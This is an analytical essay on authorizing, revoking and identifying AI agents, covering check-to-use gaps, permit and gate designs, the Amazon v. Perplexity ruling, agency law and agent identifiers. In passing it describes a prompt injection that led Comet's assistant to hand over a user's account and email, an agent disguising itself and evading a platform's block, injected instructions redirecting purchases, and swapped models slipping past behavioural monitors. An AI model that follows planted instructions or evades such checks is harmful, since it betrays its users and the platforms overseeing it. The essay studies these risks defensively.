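Security researchers have long called the gap between checking a permission and acting on it "time-of-check to time-of-use". In the classic attack, a program checks a file's permissions, and an attacker substitutes another file before the program opens it. Databases can close the gap with a transaction, which groups a check and a write so that no other change comes between them.

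Fernandez accepts locks and transactions as ways to build an atomic system, which makes the theorem close to a definition. The theorem assumes that nothing can hold back outside events. A lock can hold them back, so a system with an adequate lock doesn't count as split.

The theorem also assumes the worst possible timing. If only one process is running, nothing can change the state between the decision and the action. In a busy system, the risk may be small for each action but still add up. If the state changed at the wrong moment in one of every 100,000 writes, agents making a million writes a day would break the rule about ten times daily. That might be tolerable for a storage quota, but not for deleting customer records. Fernandez agrees that split systems have legitimate uses where a high probability of compliance is enough.

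The theorem is most useful as a warning that putting only the write inside a transaction doesn't close the gap between checking permission and acting. Many companies keep their rules in a policy engine such as Open Policy Agent (OPA) or Cedar, which checks whether an action is allowed and leaves another program to carry it out. If the transaction covers only the write, that check has finished before the transaction starts. Fernandez classes both engines as split, along with ordinary role-based and attribute-based access control. Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines, is partly atomic. It checks a new object and stores it almost together, but another request can change a shared quota in between.

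Fernandez's own Agent Control Protocol counts as atomic because it issues and uses up a single-use token in one operation on its ledger. This protects only facts in the ledger. If a file's lock exists only in the file system, the write could be inadmissible even when the ledger is up to date.

### When the action happens in someone else's system

The problem is harder when an agent's actions take effect in services its owner doesn't run, as they often do. When Alice's agent books a flight, her company has the record of whether she still wants to travel, and the airline has the records of the seat and its price. The airline can check the price and sell the seat in one transaction because it controls both, but that transaction can't include her company's record.

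Alice's company could freeze her permission until the airline replies, so that cancelling it has to wait until the booking is finished. This would keep the permission valid throughout the sale. But if the airline's reply got lost, Alice might be unable to cancel it for a long time.

Even a perfect atomic check can't protect Alice if she changes her mind after the sale. If she cancels one second later, the sale was still admissible and she still has a ticket.

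### Two designs for the last check

Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, addresses permission that is out of date or was meant for a different action. The design works like this:

1. A gateway puts the proposed action into a standard form and computes its hash. Two requests for the same email then get the same hash even if their fields are in a different order.
2. The gateway checks the action against the policy and the current state, and records the decision.
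3. If the action is allowed, the gateway signs a permit containing the action's hash, the policy version and a hash of the state.
4. The executor, the program that performs the action, refuses to act without a matching permit.

In tests on one computer, the median decision took 2.24 milliseconds. None of 50,000 attempts to act under an outdated policy succeeded, and a million copies of one request never caused it to execute twice. Fatmi also reports that 99.87% of execution attempts were covered when the tests included attempts to bypass the gateway. By the paper's definition, the remaining 0.13% ran without a valid permit, which is hard to reconcile with its report that every listed bypass failed.

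Faramesh records the decision atomically, but the executor still has to compare the permit with the current state and then act, and the file could become locked between those two steps. To close this gap, an outside service would have to take part in the check. The hash of the state also has to cover enough to catch relevant changes, without covering so much that unrelated changes keep invalidating permits.

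*Beyond Policy Engines* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different failure, in which the policy engine never receives all the rules. In the paper's simplest example, two policies must both permit an action. One allows it and the other denies it, but only the first reaches the engine. The engine returns "allow", which is correct for the policy it received, but the action should not go ahead.

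The Binding-Complete Execution Admission design uses an independent list of the policies that apply. A gate checks that the engine used each policy on the list, in the right version and from the right issuer. It also checks that the engine's answer is for this exact action, target and state, so an approval to remove one person can't authorise the removal of another. If necessary information is missing, the gate reports the case as unresolved and the action doesn't proceed.

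Wang and colleagues tested 72 scenarios with both OPA and Cedar, giving 144 results. Of these, 111 matched the expected outcome, and another 24 stopped before reaching the engine, also as expected. The gate admitted an action in only six of the 111, so the tests show much more about refusing bad requests than about allowing good ones. A later review found that the gate could still admit a payment after someone removed a required field naming the target. A second implementation, used to check the gate, had the same fault, so comparing the two had not revealed it.

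A company could use both designs. The gate would confirm that the right rules produced the answer, and the permit would tie that answer to one action. But Wang and colleagues don't claim to prove that the rules and facts are current, or to control what happens in an outside service after the gate admits an action.

### What revocation can still stop

Alice may withdraw her permission at any point in this process. Zhou and Zhang point out that what revocation can prevent depends on how far the action has progressed.

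| Stage | What revocation can do | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent sends a request | Block the request, if the service checks for revocation | The agent may use data it has already copied |
| After the agent submits it | Block further requests | The service may complete this one |
| After a timeout, with the outcome unknown | Block a retry | The first attempt may already have succeeded |
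| After delivery | Block a repeat | The recipient keeps what it received |

Revocation is most effective before a request, but it doesn't affect data the agent already has. An agent that loses access to a customer database may still have last week's export in its notes. Preventing it from using or sending that export requires separate controls on the data.

Cancelling an agent's credential doesn't cancel a request the service has already accepted, so after submission the agent's owner needs the service's cooperation. Some services let a customer cancel a pending request, recognise duplicates, or report whether a request succeeded, but many offer only some of these features.

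When the outcome of a request is unknown, duplicate detection makes a retry safe, but the agent is no longer allowed to retry once Alice has revoked her permission. She then needs a status report to find out whether the first attempt went through. Until the report arrives, Zhou and Zhang would keep a record of the request, its unknown outcome and the version of the grant that authorised it. They suggest basing recovery rules on what each service can do.

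After delivery, the owner can at best get compensation, such as a refund. A service can postpone this stage by delaying a request's effect, as Railway now does with volume deletions.

### Permissions left behind after a shutdown

Revocation can also miss permissions that exist outside the system the owner shuts down. This happened on 29 October 2026, when hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. People carried out the theft, but they used an internal AI tool along the way. According to The Block (2026), on 20 October they used it and an employee's infected computer to take control of two other engineers' devices.

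Finance.ua's *Binance опублікувала попередній звіт щодо пограбування* explains why the theft was hard to stop. The attackers had used Binance's signing service to create permissions on the Ethereum blockchain that gave a program they controlled partial rights over one of the exchange's wallets. Binance suspended withdrawals and switched off services for its internet-connected wallets, but the permissions remained in force because they worked independently of those services. To revoke them, Binance had to develop a special procedure and send separate blockchain transactions.

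The Straits Times reported in *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) that cryptocurrency was still leaving nearly four hours after the first theft. The last unauthorised transfer had been pending on the network for some time before it went through.

An AI agent could leave similar permissions behind even without an attacker. It might create a sharing link, a mail-forwarding rule or a new API key as part of its work, and disabling its login might not remove any of them. The agent's owner would need a record of each one and a way to cancel it.

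### Revoking one branch of a delegation graph

Authority that an agent has passed on is also hard to withdraw cleanly. Sweeney's cascading revocation may be enough for a single chain, but Alice's and Bob's assistants might use the same translation agent. If Alice's cancellation disabled everything her assistant had delegated to, Bob's translations would stop too.

VERA, a 2026 design that Zhou and Zhang describe briefly, revokes individual links in the delegation graph. A shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent path of authorization remains valid. The translation agent could therefore keep working for Bob if his authority didn't depend on the link Alice had revoked.

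This rule determines whether the agent keeps its access, but the agent might still use that access to finish Alice's translation. To prevent this, each request would have to name the delegation it relies on, and the service would have to check that particular path.

### Authority that changes with the evidence

Revocation usually depends on someone deciding to withdraw a permission. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes reassessing an agent's authority whenever the evidence or conditions that justified it change.

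In one example, a company lets an agent trade on its own because tests showed that it performed well under certain market conditions. Then the market becomes far more volatile. The test results are still genuine but no longer apply. The system might lower the agent's trading limit, require human approval, or allow the agent only to make recommendations. It could restore the agent's authority when conditions improve or new tests justify it, but never beyond a ceiling set by the company.

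Each change in authority gets a new version number, called an epoch. Suppose the system approves an order under epoch 41 and places it in a queue. While the order waits, new evidence lowers the trading limit and starts epoch 42. The enforcement point then rejects the order because its epoch is out of date, even though nobody has edited a policy or revoked a credential. If the company allows another attempt, the order needs full authorization under epoch 42. This applies even to an order well below the new limit, which is reasonable when changes are rare but could cause delays when they are frequent.

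In Shajari's tests, which covered only trading, a local gateway rejected outdated orders before they reached a simulated broker. Shajari acknowledges that how strong the protection is depends on how the system commits the final action. An outdated order could still go through if the epoch changes after the gateway checks the order but before the broker executes it.

Continuous reassessment also requires someone to identify which facts the agent's authority depends on, and a reliable way to detect when those facts change. A trading system can monitor volatility automatically, but McGuinness's research agent had no similar signal that its task was over.

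## Amazon v. Perplexity: whose action is it in law?

A token can show that an agent was acting for Alice, but not whether the law treats the agent's act as hers, as that of the company that supplies the agent, or as both. On 4 August 2026 a US appeals court partly answered that question in a dispute over software that shops on Amazon for its users. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, it was the first federal appeals court to consider whether agents acting for users may legally access online platforms.

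### The complaint

Perplexity, an AI company best known for its search engine, makes a web browser called Comet. Comet has an optional assistant that can carry out tasks on websites, including in accounts the user is logged in to. Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025.

The dispute was by then a year old. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* (2025) gives the dates from the complaint. In November 2024 Amazon objected to an earlier Perplexity feature, "Buy with Pro", which placed customers' orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity itself managed, and Perplexity agreed to stop. In August 2025 Amazon found Comet's assistant operating in customers' accounts and told Perplexity that agents had to operate openly. Amazon blocked the assistant on 19 August, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block.

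The assistant works like this:

1. A user who is logged in to Amazon asks the assistant to find or buy something.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The browser on the user's computer follows the instructions. Only this browser communicates with Amazon.

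Browsers normally send each website a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would have shown Amazon that an agent was active, and Comet sent the same string as Google Chrome. In the terms of OAuth token exchange, this was impersonation, because Amazon received requests that looked like the customer's own.

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. To win under the CFAA, a company has to show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization or in excess of it, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Amazon put its damages at well over $260,000.

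### The March injunction

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon", as Courthouse News quoted her.

She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, decided in 2016. Power ran a rival social network and accessed Facebook through the accounts of users who had agreed to this. It continued after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop. The court held that Power needed permission both from the users, who controlled their own pages, and from Facebook, which stored the data on its servers. Under this rule, even perfect proof that Alice had delegated her shopping would not have helped Perplexity, because Amazon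 had refused permission.

The injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems and ordered it to delete the customer data its agent had collected there (Cooley, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, 2026). Perplexity appealed the next day. The order never took effect because the courts put it on hold during the appeal (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, *Who's Really at the Keyboard*, 2026).

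McCarthy (2026), in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service*, called the March opinion a "shockingly poor effort" because it didn't address whether an AI agent is more like a browser or a human assistant with a borrowed login, or whether agency law was relevant. He also thought the facts differed from those in *Power Ventures*. Power copied Facebook users' information into its own service and used their contacts to advertise itself, whereas a Comet user is still shopping on Amazon. The facts do differ, but not enough to set the precedent aside, because the decision in *Power Ventures* depended on Facebook having withdrawn permission, and Amazon had done the same.

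### The Ninth Circuit's reasoning

The appeals court first asked who accessed the computer, a question not addressed in *Power Ventures*. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The three judges took "access" to mean entering the computer system itself, and "whoever" to mean a person. They called the assistant, however advanced, "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

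The court had ruled out the software, but Perplexity could still be the one who accessed Amazon, because the definition of "whoever" that the court cited includes companies. The court chose between Perplexity and the user by looking at how the messages travelled. Perplexity's servers received screenshots and returned instructions but never contacted Amazon directly. The user's browser did, so the court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon, with the assistant's help.

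The court then had to address its own precedent, *Power Ventures*. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the judges in that case assumed Power had accessed Facebook and focused on whether the access was authorized. Power had also directly caused messages to be sent on Facebook's site. The court found *Meta v. BrandTotal* more similar. That case concerned a browser extension that passively collected data already sent to the user's computer. Comet's assistant does more than that extension did, but in both cases the company's servers did not contact the platform's servers.

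The CFAA carries criminal as well as civil penalties, so the judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. On Amazon's reading, people who asked the assistant to shop for them might have been guilty of conspiracy or of aiding and abetting a hacking offence.

The California claim failed for much the same reason. That statute defines access more broadly, but the court held that it also concerns the person who accesses a computer or causes the access. The court did not accept on this record that a company causes access when its servers choose every click, though one could argue that it does.

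Finally, the judges considered who would suffer more from an injunction. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), they found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and abstract, since much of it amounted to a claim that the assistant might not pick the best price or product. Amazon's security concerns did not convince them either. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

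### What the court left open

The ruling is narrow. The court wrote that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence). It also left open whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the assistant in a way that meant Perplexity itself entered Amazon's servers. "Buy with Pro" would have been a harder case for Perplexity, because the accounts were its own.

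The court found that Perplexity did not access Amazon, so it did not need to decide whether a user's permission is enough. *Power Ventures* therefore remains good law on that point. A provider whose servers do contact a platform may still need the platform's permission as well as the user's.

According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Ropes & Gray recall that such terms mattered in LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ, a company that collected data from public profiles. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the CFAA in 2022, but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

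The footnote also moves some of the risk to customers, because a user who is treated as having accessed Amazon may also have broken its rules. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's articles, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Comet's users, perhaps even under the CFAA. A criminal case looks unlikely, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people don't break the statute merely by using permitted access for a forbidden purpose. Amazon could much more easily close users' accounts. According to Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, the court record contained no sign that Amazon had closed anyone's account for using the assistant.

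On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless". The court refused on 10 September and left its August decision in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. That decision had already sent the case back to the district court. It concerned only Amazon's likelihood of success, so Amazon could still win with better evidence or on other grounds.

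### Whose errand it was

The court's test depends on which computer contacts Amazon, which is weak evidence of who is in charge. At the hearing, Amazon's lawyer argued that if someone cut the connection to Perplexity, the shopping would stop, so the user could not be the only one accessing the site. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former Mozilla employee, replies that the shopping depends on that connection only because of how Perplexity built the product. Perplexity could have shipped a less powerful model that ran entirely on the user's machine, and Amazon would probably have objected just as much.

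The same post points out that the opposite can happen, with a provider sending its own commands through a user's browser for purposes the user knows nothing about. The traffic would still come from the user's computer, but few people would say the user was responsible for it.

The test may also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent works on a virtual computer that OpenAI provides, and Wu expects more agents to run this way. Alice could then give two products the same instruction, and a court might treat the visit to Amazon as her action with one product and as the provider's with the other.

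Wu would ask instead whom the agent was acting for. He would presume that a provider whose agent follows the user's directions shares the user's right of access. The platform could rebut this by showing that the provider had used the session for its own ends, such as building a price database. Orin Kerr, a longtime CFAA scholar, proposes a similar test in Reason's *AI Agents and the CFAA*. Under his test, someone who logs in with another person's password is authorized if and only if they are acting as that person's agent. He compares this to a case in which an employee had a key to his employer's house so that he could feed the pets, and a court held that he trespassed when he later used it to enter for another reason.

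The errand test fits the idea of delegation better than the court's test because it depends on what the user asked for. But Amazon can't see what Alice told her assistant. Wu answers that Amazon can examine the requests that reach its servers and obtain the rest during a lawsuit. That may be enough for a trial, but a platform deciding whether to let a request through would need some evidence of the delegation when the request arrives.

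Wu also defends Perplexity's evasion of the August block, arguing that the customers' passwords still worked and Amazon objected only to their choice of software. This is the most doubtful part of the argument. *Van Buren* compares authorization to a gate that is either up or down, but the Supreme Court expressly left open what counts as a gate. Amazon had both refused permission and put up a technical block, which Perplexity deliberately evaded.

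### When the agent exceeds its instructions

In agency law, one person (the agent) acts for another (the principal), and what the agent does with actual or apparent authority binds the principal. Actual authority covers what the principal has told the agent to do, expressly or by implication, and whatever is necessary or incidental to doing it. Apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent has authority. A shop manager whose employer has privately forbidden large orders may still bind the employer to one if the supplier had no way of knowing about the restriction.

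An AI agent isn't an agent in this sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The Ninth Circuit said something similar about the assistant. The company that provides the program could be an agent, though, and courts could borrow the rules about authority to decide when a program's action binds its user.

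Suppose Alice asks an AI assistant to buy a toaster for under $100. The table compares the legal consequences if the assistant is simply a tool with those under the rules of agency. The Ninth Circuit was deciding who had accessed a computer, so applying its reasoning to who made a contract goes well beyond the case.

| What happens | The assistant is a tool | The rules of agency apply |
|---|---|---|
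| It buys a toaster for $80 | Alice bought it | Alice bought it, because she gave actual authority |
| It misreads the limit and buys one for $400 | Alice bought it, though she may have a claim against the provider | Alice is bound only if there was apparent authority |
| A hidden instruction makes it buy a phone for a stranger | Unclear, because the stranger was arguably the one using the tool | Alice is bound only if there was apparent authority |
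| The provider uses her session to collect prices for itself | The provider was using the tool | The provider acted outside its authority and answers for it |

With the $400 toaster, treating the assistant as a tool favours Amazon. The order came from Alice's browser and account, so what she typed into Comet doesn't matter to Amazon, just as it wouldn't matter if she had clicked the wrong button. Agency law takes her limit into account, but protects a seller who could not have known about it.

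Apparent authority is awkward to apply when the agent is hidden, because the seller has to believe that an agent has authority. Amazon saw Chrome's user-agent string and would have believed that it was dealing with Alice herself. A court might still hold her to the purchase because she had let the software use her account. If the agent had identified itself and presented a signed $100 limit, as AP2's mandates allow, disclosure would have protected Alice as well as Amazon, because Amazon could hardly have claimed to believe that $400 was authorized.

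European law reaches a similar result, according to Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting*. The software has no will of its own, and what it accepts binds the principal only if it acted within the authority granted or, again, had apparent authority.

None of this decides who finally bears the loss. Alice might have to pay Amazon and then recover the money from Perplexity. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* predicts that negligence will become a leading basis for such claims. Courts would ask whether a company took reasonable care in choosing, testing and monitoring an agent, and whether the vendor warned of foreseeable risks. The loss from the PocketOS deletion could fall on one or more of three companies: PocketOS as the agent's user, Cursor as its supplier and Railway as the database's host.

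In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline tried to blame the software itself. Its chatbot had told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying, but the airline's policy, on another page of its website, did not allow this. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

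The tribunal based its finding on negligent misrepresentation rather than agency law, and its decisions don't bind other courts. But the principle has held up well. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford white paper that argues that a system's autonomy should not, by itself, create a gap in responsibility. Air Canada's chatbot spoke for the company that deployed it, while Comet's assistant shops for the user, so the responsible party can differ, but it isn't the software in either case.

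Kolt (2026) is more doubtful about how far agency law can go. Agency law usually relies on incentives, monitoring and enforcement to control agents, but these may not work on software that makes decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. Kolt argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to make AI agents visible and establish liability.

Official guidance has so far done more to make agents visible than to assign liability. NIST's October 2026 principles call for traceable agents, but they are advice on designing identity systems and don't settle who is legally liable. Congress may go further. Senator Mark Warner has introduced the AI AGENT Act of 2026, a pending bill that would create a federal framework for consumer-facing agents, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

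### Disclosure and the choice of assistant

Amazon has good reasons for wanting to know when an agent is present. Its lawyer argued in a letter to Perplexity, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), that a service needs this information to monitor agents and to restrict those that put customers' data at risk. Researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, demonstrated this risk by showing that a malicious Reddit page could get Comet to hand over a user's Perplexity account and email. Amazon also has to detect agents' visits so that it can leave them out of advertisers' bills, because it charges only for ads that people see.

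Amazon has a financial interest in keeping other companies' shopping agents off its site. Its advertising revenue was $17.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and an agent can ignore sponsored products and rank the rest by what its user wants. Perplexity said Amazon objected because agents "don't have eyeballs" for its ads. Amazon also runs its own shopping agent, "Buy for Me", which makes purchases on other retailers' sites.

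People have long used browsers that block ads, translate pages or read them aloud, without asking each website's permission. Educated Guesswork warns that Amazon's argument would let a site ban an ad blocker in its terms and then sue the company that made it. Mozilla and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported Perplexity in court. The Knight First Amendment Institute added that a broad reading of the CFAA could also outlaw tools that journalists and researchers use to study online platforms through access that users volunteer.

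Copying Chrome's user-agent string is also less sinister than Amazon's complaint suggested. Websites often switch off features for browsers they don't recognise, so smaller browsers imitate the popular ones. Vivaldi mostly uses Chrome's string, and Brave often does something similar. Still, Amazon had asked Perplexity to identify its agent, and alleged that other browsers with agents identified theirs. McCarthy hopes that courts will come to protect "disclosed, user-directed software", but Comet's assistant, though directed by its users, was not disclosed.

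A law could require agents to identify themselves and also allow large platforms to refuse them only on limited grounds, such as fraud or a demonstrated security risk. Without that limit, an agent that identifies itself risks being blocked while a disguised one gets through, so Perplexity had little reason to identify its agent. Other companies are settling agents' access by agreement. Shopify, for example, now lets agents find products and check out through its own systems.

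Amazon would have learned very little even from an accurate user-agent string. Any program can send any string, so the string doesn't prove that the software is Comet, that Alice sent the software, or that she wanted a toaster.

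## Agent identifiers: what makes it the same agent?

A digital signature would have given Amazon better evidence of identity than a user-agent string, because only someone with the right key can produce it. But Amazon would still have had to know whether the signature identified Perplexity, a particular version of the assistant, or the session Alice had open that afternoon. When Perplexity changes the model or Alice opens a second session, that choice determines which permissions and history carry over.

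*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, October 2026) proposes giving each agent a single identity that ties several of these things together.

### Four layers and a time limit

| Layer | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic fingerprint | The model, its version and its configuration | A hash of the model's weights; version 2.1 |
| Behavioural fingerprint | How the agent performs over a period | 95% of responses within 220 milliseconds; 3% of requests refused |
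| Cryptographic identity | An identifier and its public key | `did:ethr:0x742d...` |
| Delegation | The owner, the permission and its dates | Alice allows trades of up to $50,000 for 30 days |

The identifier in the third row is a decentralized identifier (DID), which an agent's operator generates from a public key without asking any company to issue it. Anyone can use the DID to look up the public key in records stored on a blockchain, then send the agent a random message to sign and check the signature. Ramil and colleagues considered email addresses instead, but these need a trusted provider, and agents may appear, multiply and disappear within seconds across organisations that share no provider.

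The other layers rely on verifiable credentials, the signed statements that South and colleagues also considered. An auditor could sign one about the model. Alice signs the delegation credential, which names her as the issuer and the agent's DID as the subject. In the main example the agent is AgentX, a trading bot. The software controlling the wallet lets AgentX take action p at time t only if:

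Alice owns AgentX ∧ she has delegated p to it ∧ t_start ≤ t ≤ t_end ∧ she has not revoked the delegation

The permission lapses after 30 days. Like Niyikiza's price limit, the condition would cap each trade but not the month's trading, because it includes no running total.

Trades above $10,000 must also wait 64 blockchain blocks, about 13 minutes, so that Alice can stop them. A revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final, which leaves her just under nine minutes to act. In the example, she revokes the delegation about a minute after AgentX submits a $50,000 trade, and the trade fails.

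### Swapped models, swarms and denials

An operator could register a respectable model, build up a good record with it, and then quietly switch to a cheaper or malicious one. The registered hash doesn't prevent this. Outsiders can't recompute it because the weights are secret, and the framework doesn't use the special hardware that could verify them. Instead, the framework monitors the agent's behaviour for changes. For example, AgentX normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15, and a change of more than 45 milliseconds raises an alarm, so Alice gets an alert when the response time reaches 280.

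This would catch a careless swap. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that a slow network can cause a false alarm, and that the check will miss a model that stays within the tolerance on every measure. A model altered to favour an accomplice's trades, for example, might respond as fast as before. The agent also signs its own performance records. Its signature shows that nobody changed the records later, but not that they were true when it signed them.

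In a Sybil attack, one operator creates many identities that appear independent. The paper's "Sybil and Impersonation Resistance" theorem proves only that nobody can pose as an existing agent without its key. The defence against creating many identities is the blockchain's fee for each registration. Ramil and colleagues call this fee prohibitively expensive for an attacker, although their threat model assumes that attackers can register identifiers and copy models at negligible cost.

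An owner might also deny responsibility after a disastrous trade. Alice's signature on the ownership record makes this hard to do, as long as someone can link the key to her.

Ramil and colleagues did not build the framework or run any experiments. The numbers for AgentX are illustrative, and the guarantee against model swapping assumes that a swapped model will behave measurably differently. They list existing software for issuing DIDs and credentials that a developer could use to build a first version. Measuring how often real model swaps trigger the alarm would be more useful than proving another theorem, because the whole behavioural layer depends on the alarm detecting them.

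### From chat sessions to signed requests

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed identifiers for agents and compared them to an aircraft's tail number, which people can use to look up that plane's maintenance and incident history. Each ID belongs to an instance, roughly one user's chat session. The ID combines a unique string with information such as test results, past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that this one created or that created it.

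Chan and colleagues use the example of a telephone scam to show why the links between instances matter. A user's agent starts several sub-agents, perhaps with different AI providers, and each makes calls. If the phone company records their IDs, investigators can follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that police might find the user anyway by tracing network addresses, and that a scammer could choose a provider that issues no IDs. They recommend limited trials, mainly for large payments and for contacting people, and want services to stay open to AI systems without an ID.

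Companies have since deployed mostly coarser identifiers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that only seven of 30 agents published stable user-agent strings and network addresses that a website could check. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. According to CHEQ, a company that sells bot detection, Google began signing its bots' requests in June 2026, and Shopify announced in May that it does the same.

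Web Bot Auth, which Meunier and Major (2026) describe in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a September draft, uses a web address as the identifier. The operator publishes its public keys there and can replace a key without changing the address, so a website can still tell that it is dealing with the same party as last week. Meunier and Major specify that a valid signature does not establish who operates the agent, whether it is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request.

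Identifiers used inside companies come closer to identifying individual agents. Microsoft gives each agent its own ID, with permissions inherited from a template called a blueprint. AGNTCY issues an "Agent Badge", a verifiable credential containing the agent's published description. Checking the badge shows who published the description, but the recipient must still decide whether to trust that publisher. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having identities of their own, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

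### Five things an identifier could name

Otsuka and colleagues separate the identity of a model from that of a configured agent, a running process and a grant of authority, and warn that confusing them leads to the wrong controls. An identifier could also refer to a chat session, as in Chan and colleagues' work, or to a logical agent, such as a company's complaints assistant, which customers treat as one thing even if fifty processes answer their letters.

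The table asks whether it is still the same agent after each of four events.

| The identifier names | Model update | New system prompt | Copy | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A configured product | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A running process | Yes, if the model runs elsewhere | Yes, unless the process restarts | No | Yes |
| One conversation | No | Probably | No, but linked to the original | Yes |
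| A logical agent | Yes | Yes, as a new revision | Only if someone coordinates the copies | Yes |

For conversations, the answers mostly follow Chan and colleagues' rules. Their identifier has one part for the system and one for the instance, and the system part changes with the underlying model. If a user branches a conversation, each branch gets its own ID with a link to the common ancestor. A reloaded conversation keeps its old ID because earlier incidents may still help explain its behaviour. Chan and colleagues list the system prompt among the facts attached to an ID, so changing it would probably not create a new instance.

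Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, treat the model as replaceable. They say an agent consists of its recorded identity, its memory and its "body", which includes its code, prompts and tools. A working agent kept its identity, memory and past tasks when they moved it to another server, from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude, and to a different chat service. In a supervised test, all five round trips between Codex and another system, Muse, succeeded on the first attempt.

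Zhao and Zhao tested whether the records survived, but not whether the agent behaved the same way afterwards. A customer who trusted the complaints assistant because of how the old model handled refunds would have little reason to trust the new model as much. An identifier for the weights wouldn't help much either, since a new system prompt can turn an assistant that drafts refunds into one that pays them.

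Copying causes the most trouble for a logical agent. If someone copies its files to a second server, the copy has the same name and memory, and both can claim to be the original. Zhao and Zhao therefore stop the old copy before starting the new one, and give the new one a higher authority number so that cooperating systems reject requests from the old one. This doesn't stop a thief whose copy has working credentials, so somebody has to revoke those credentials.

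Prompt injection leaves the identifier unchanged in every row, although it may change what the agent does more than any of the other events. If the agent has saved the injected text in its memory, a migration that preserves the memory will copy that text to the new server. Chan and colleagues suggest that an auditor could inspect a conversation for injections and add a certificate to its ID. The auditor would have to read the whole conversation, and the certificate would be out of date once the agent opened another document.

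No single row works for every purpose. A company recalling a faulty model has to find every agent that uses its weights, while an investigator looking into one letter needs the conversation. A useful log would record both, along with the process and the system prompt version. For permissions, the logical agent is probably the most practical choice, provided that a new model or prompt triggers a review of what the agent may do.

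### What workload identity proves

Identifiers for running processes are the most mature of the five. The main standard is SPIFFE, which cloud companies already used for ordinary software:

1. The agent program starts and requests an identity.
2. An issuing service gathers evidence about it, such as where it is running and whether its software matches an approved version. This check is called attestation.
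3. If the evidence satisfies the company's rules, the service issues a short-lived certificate linking the program's name to a key.
4. The program uses the key to prove its identity to other systems.

Kasselman and colleagues would repeat the check at each certificate renewal and require stronger evidence, for example from secure hardware, where the risk is higher.

The certificate proves that a program which passed these checks holds this key, so its value depends on the checks. It usually covers the program that calls the language model, not the model itself, which may run on another company's servers. Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity authenticates "the container and not the content". An injected instruction is content, so a program that receives one still passes the checks.

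Google Cloud offers SPIFFE identities for agents, with certificates that last 24 hours and logs that show both the agent and the user it acted for. Each identity is tied to the cloud resource that hosts the agent. If a company deletes an agent and deploys another with the same name, code and configuration, the replacement gets a new identity and needs its permissions granted again. Zhao and Zhao would call the replacement the same agent if it kept the original's memory and authorised line of succession. Google's rule is safer for permissions, because nobody can inherit them by reusing a name, but it splits the agent's history between two identities.

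### The host holds the key

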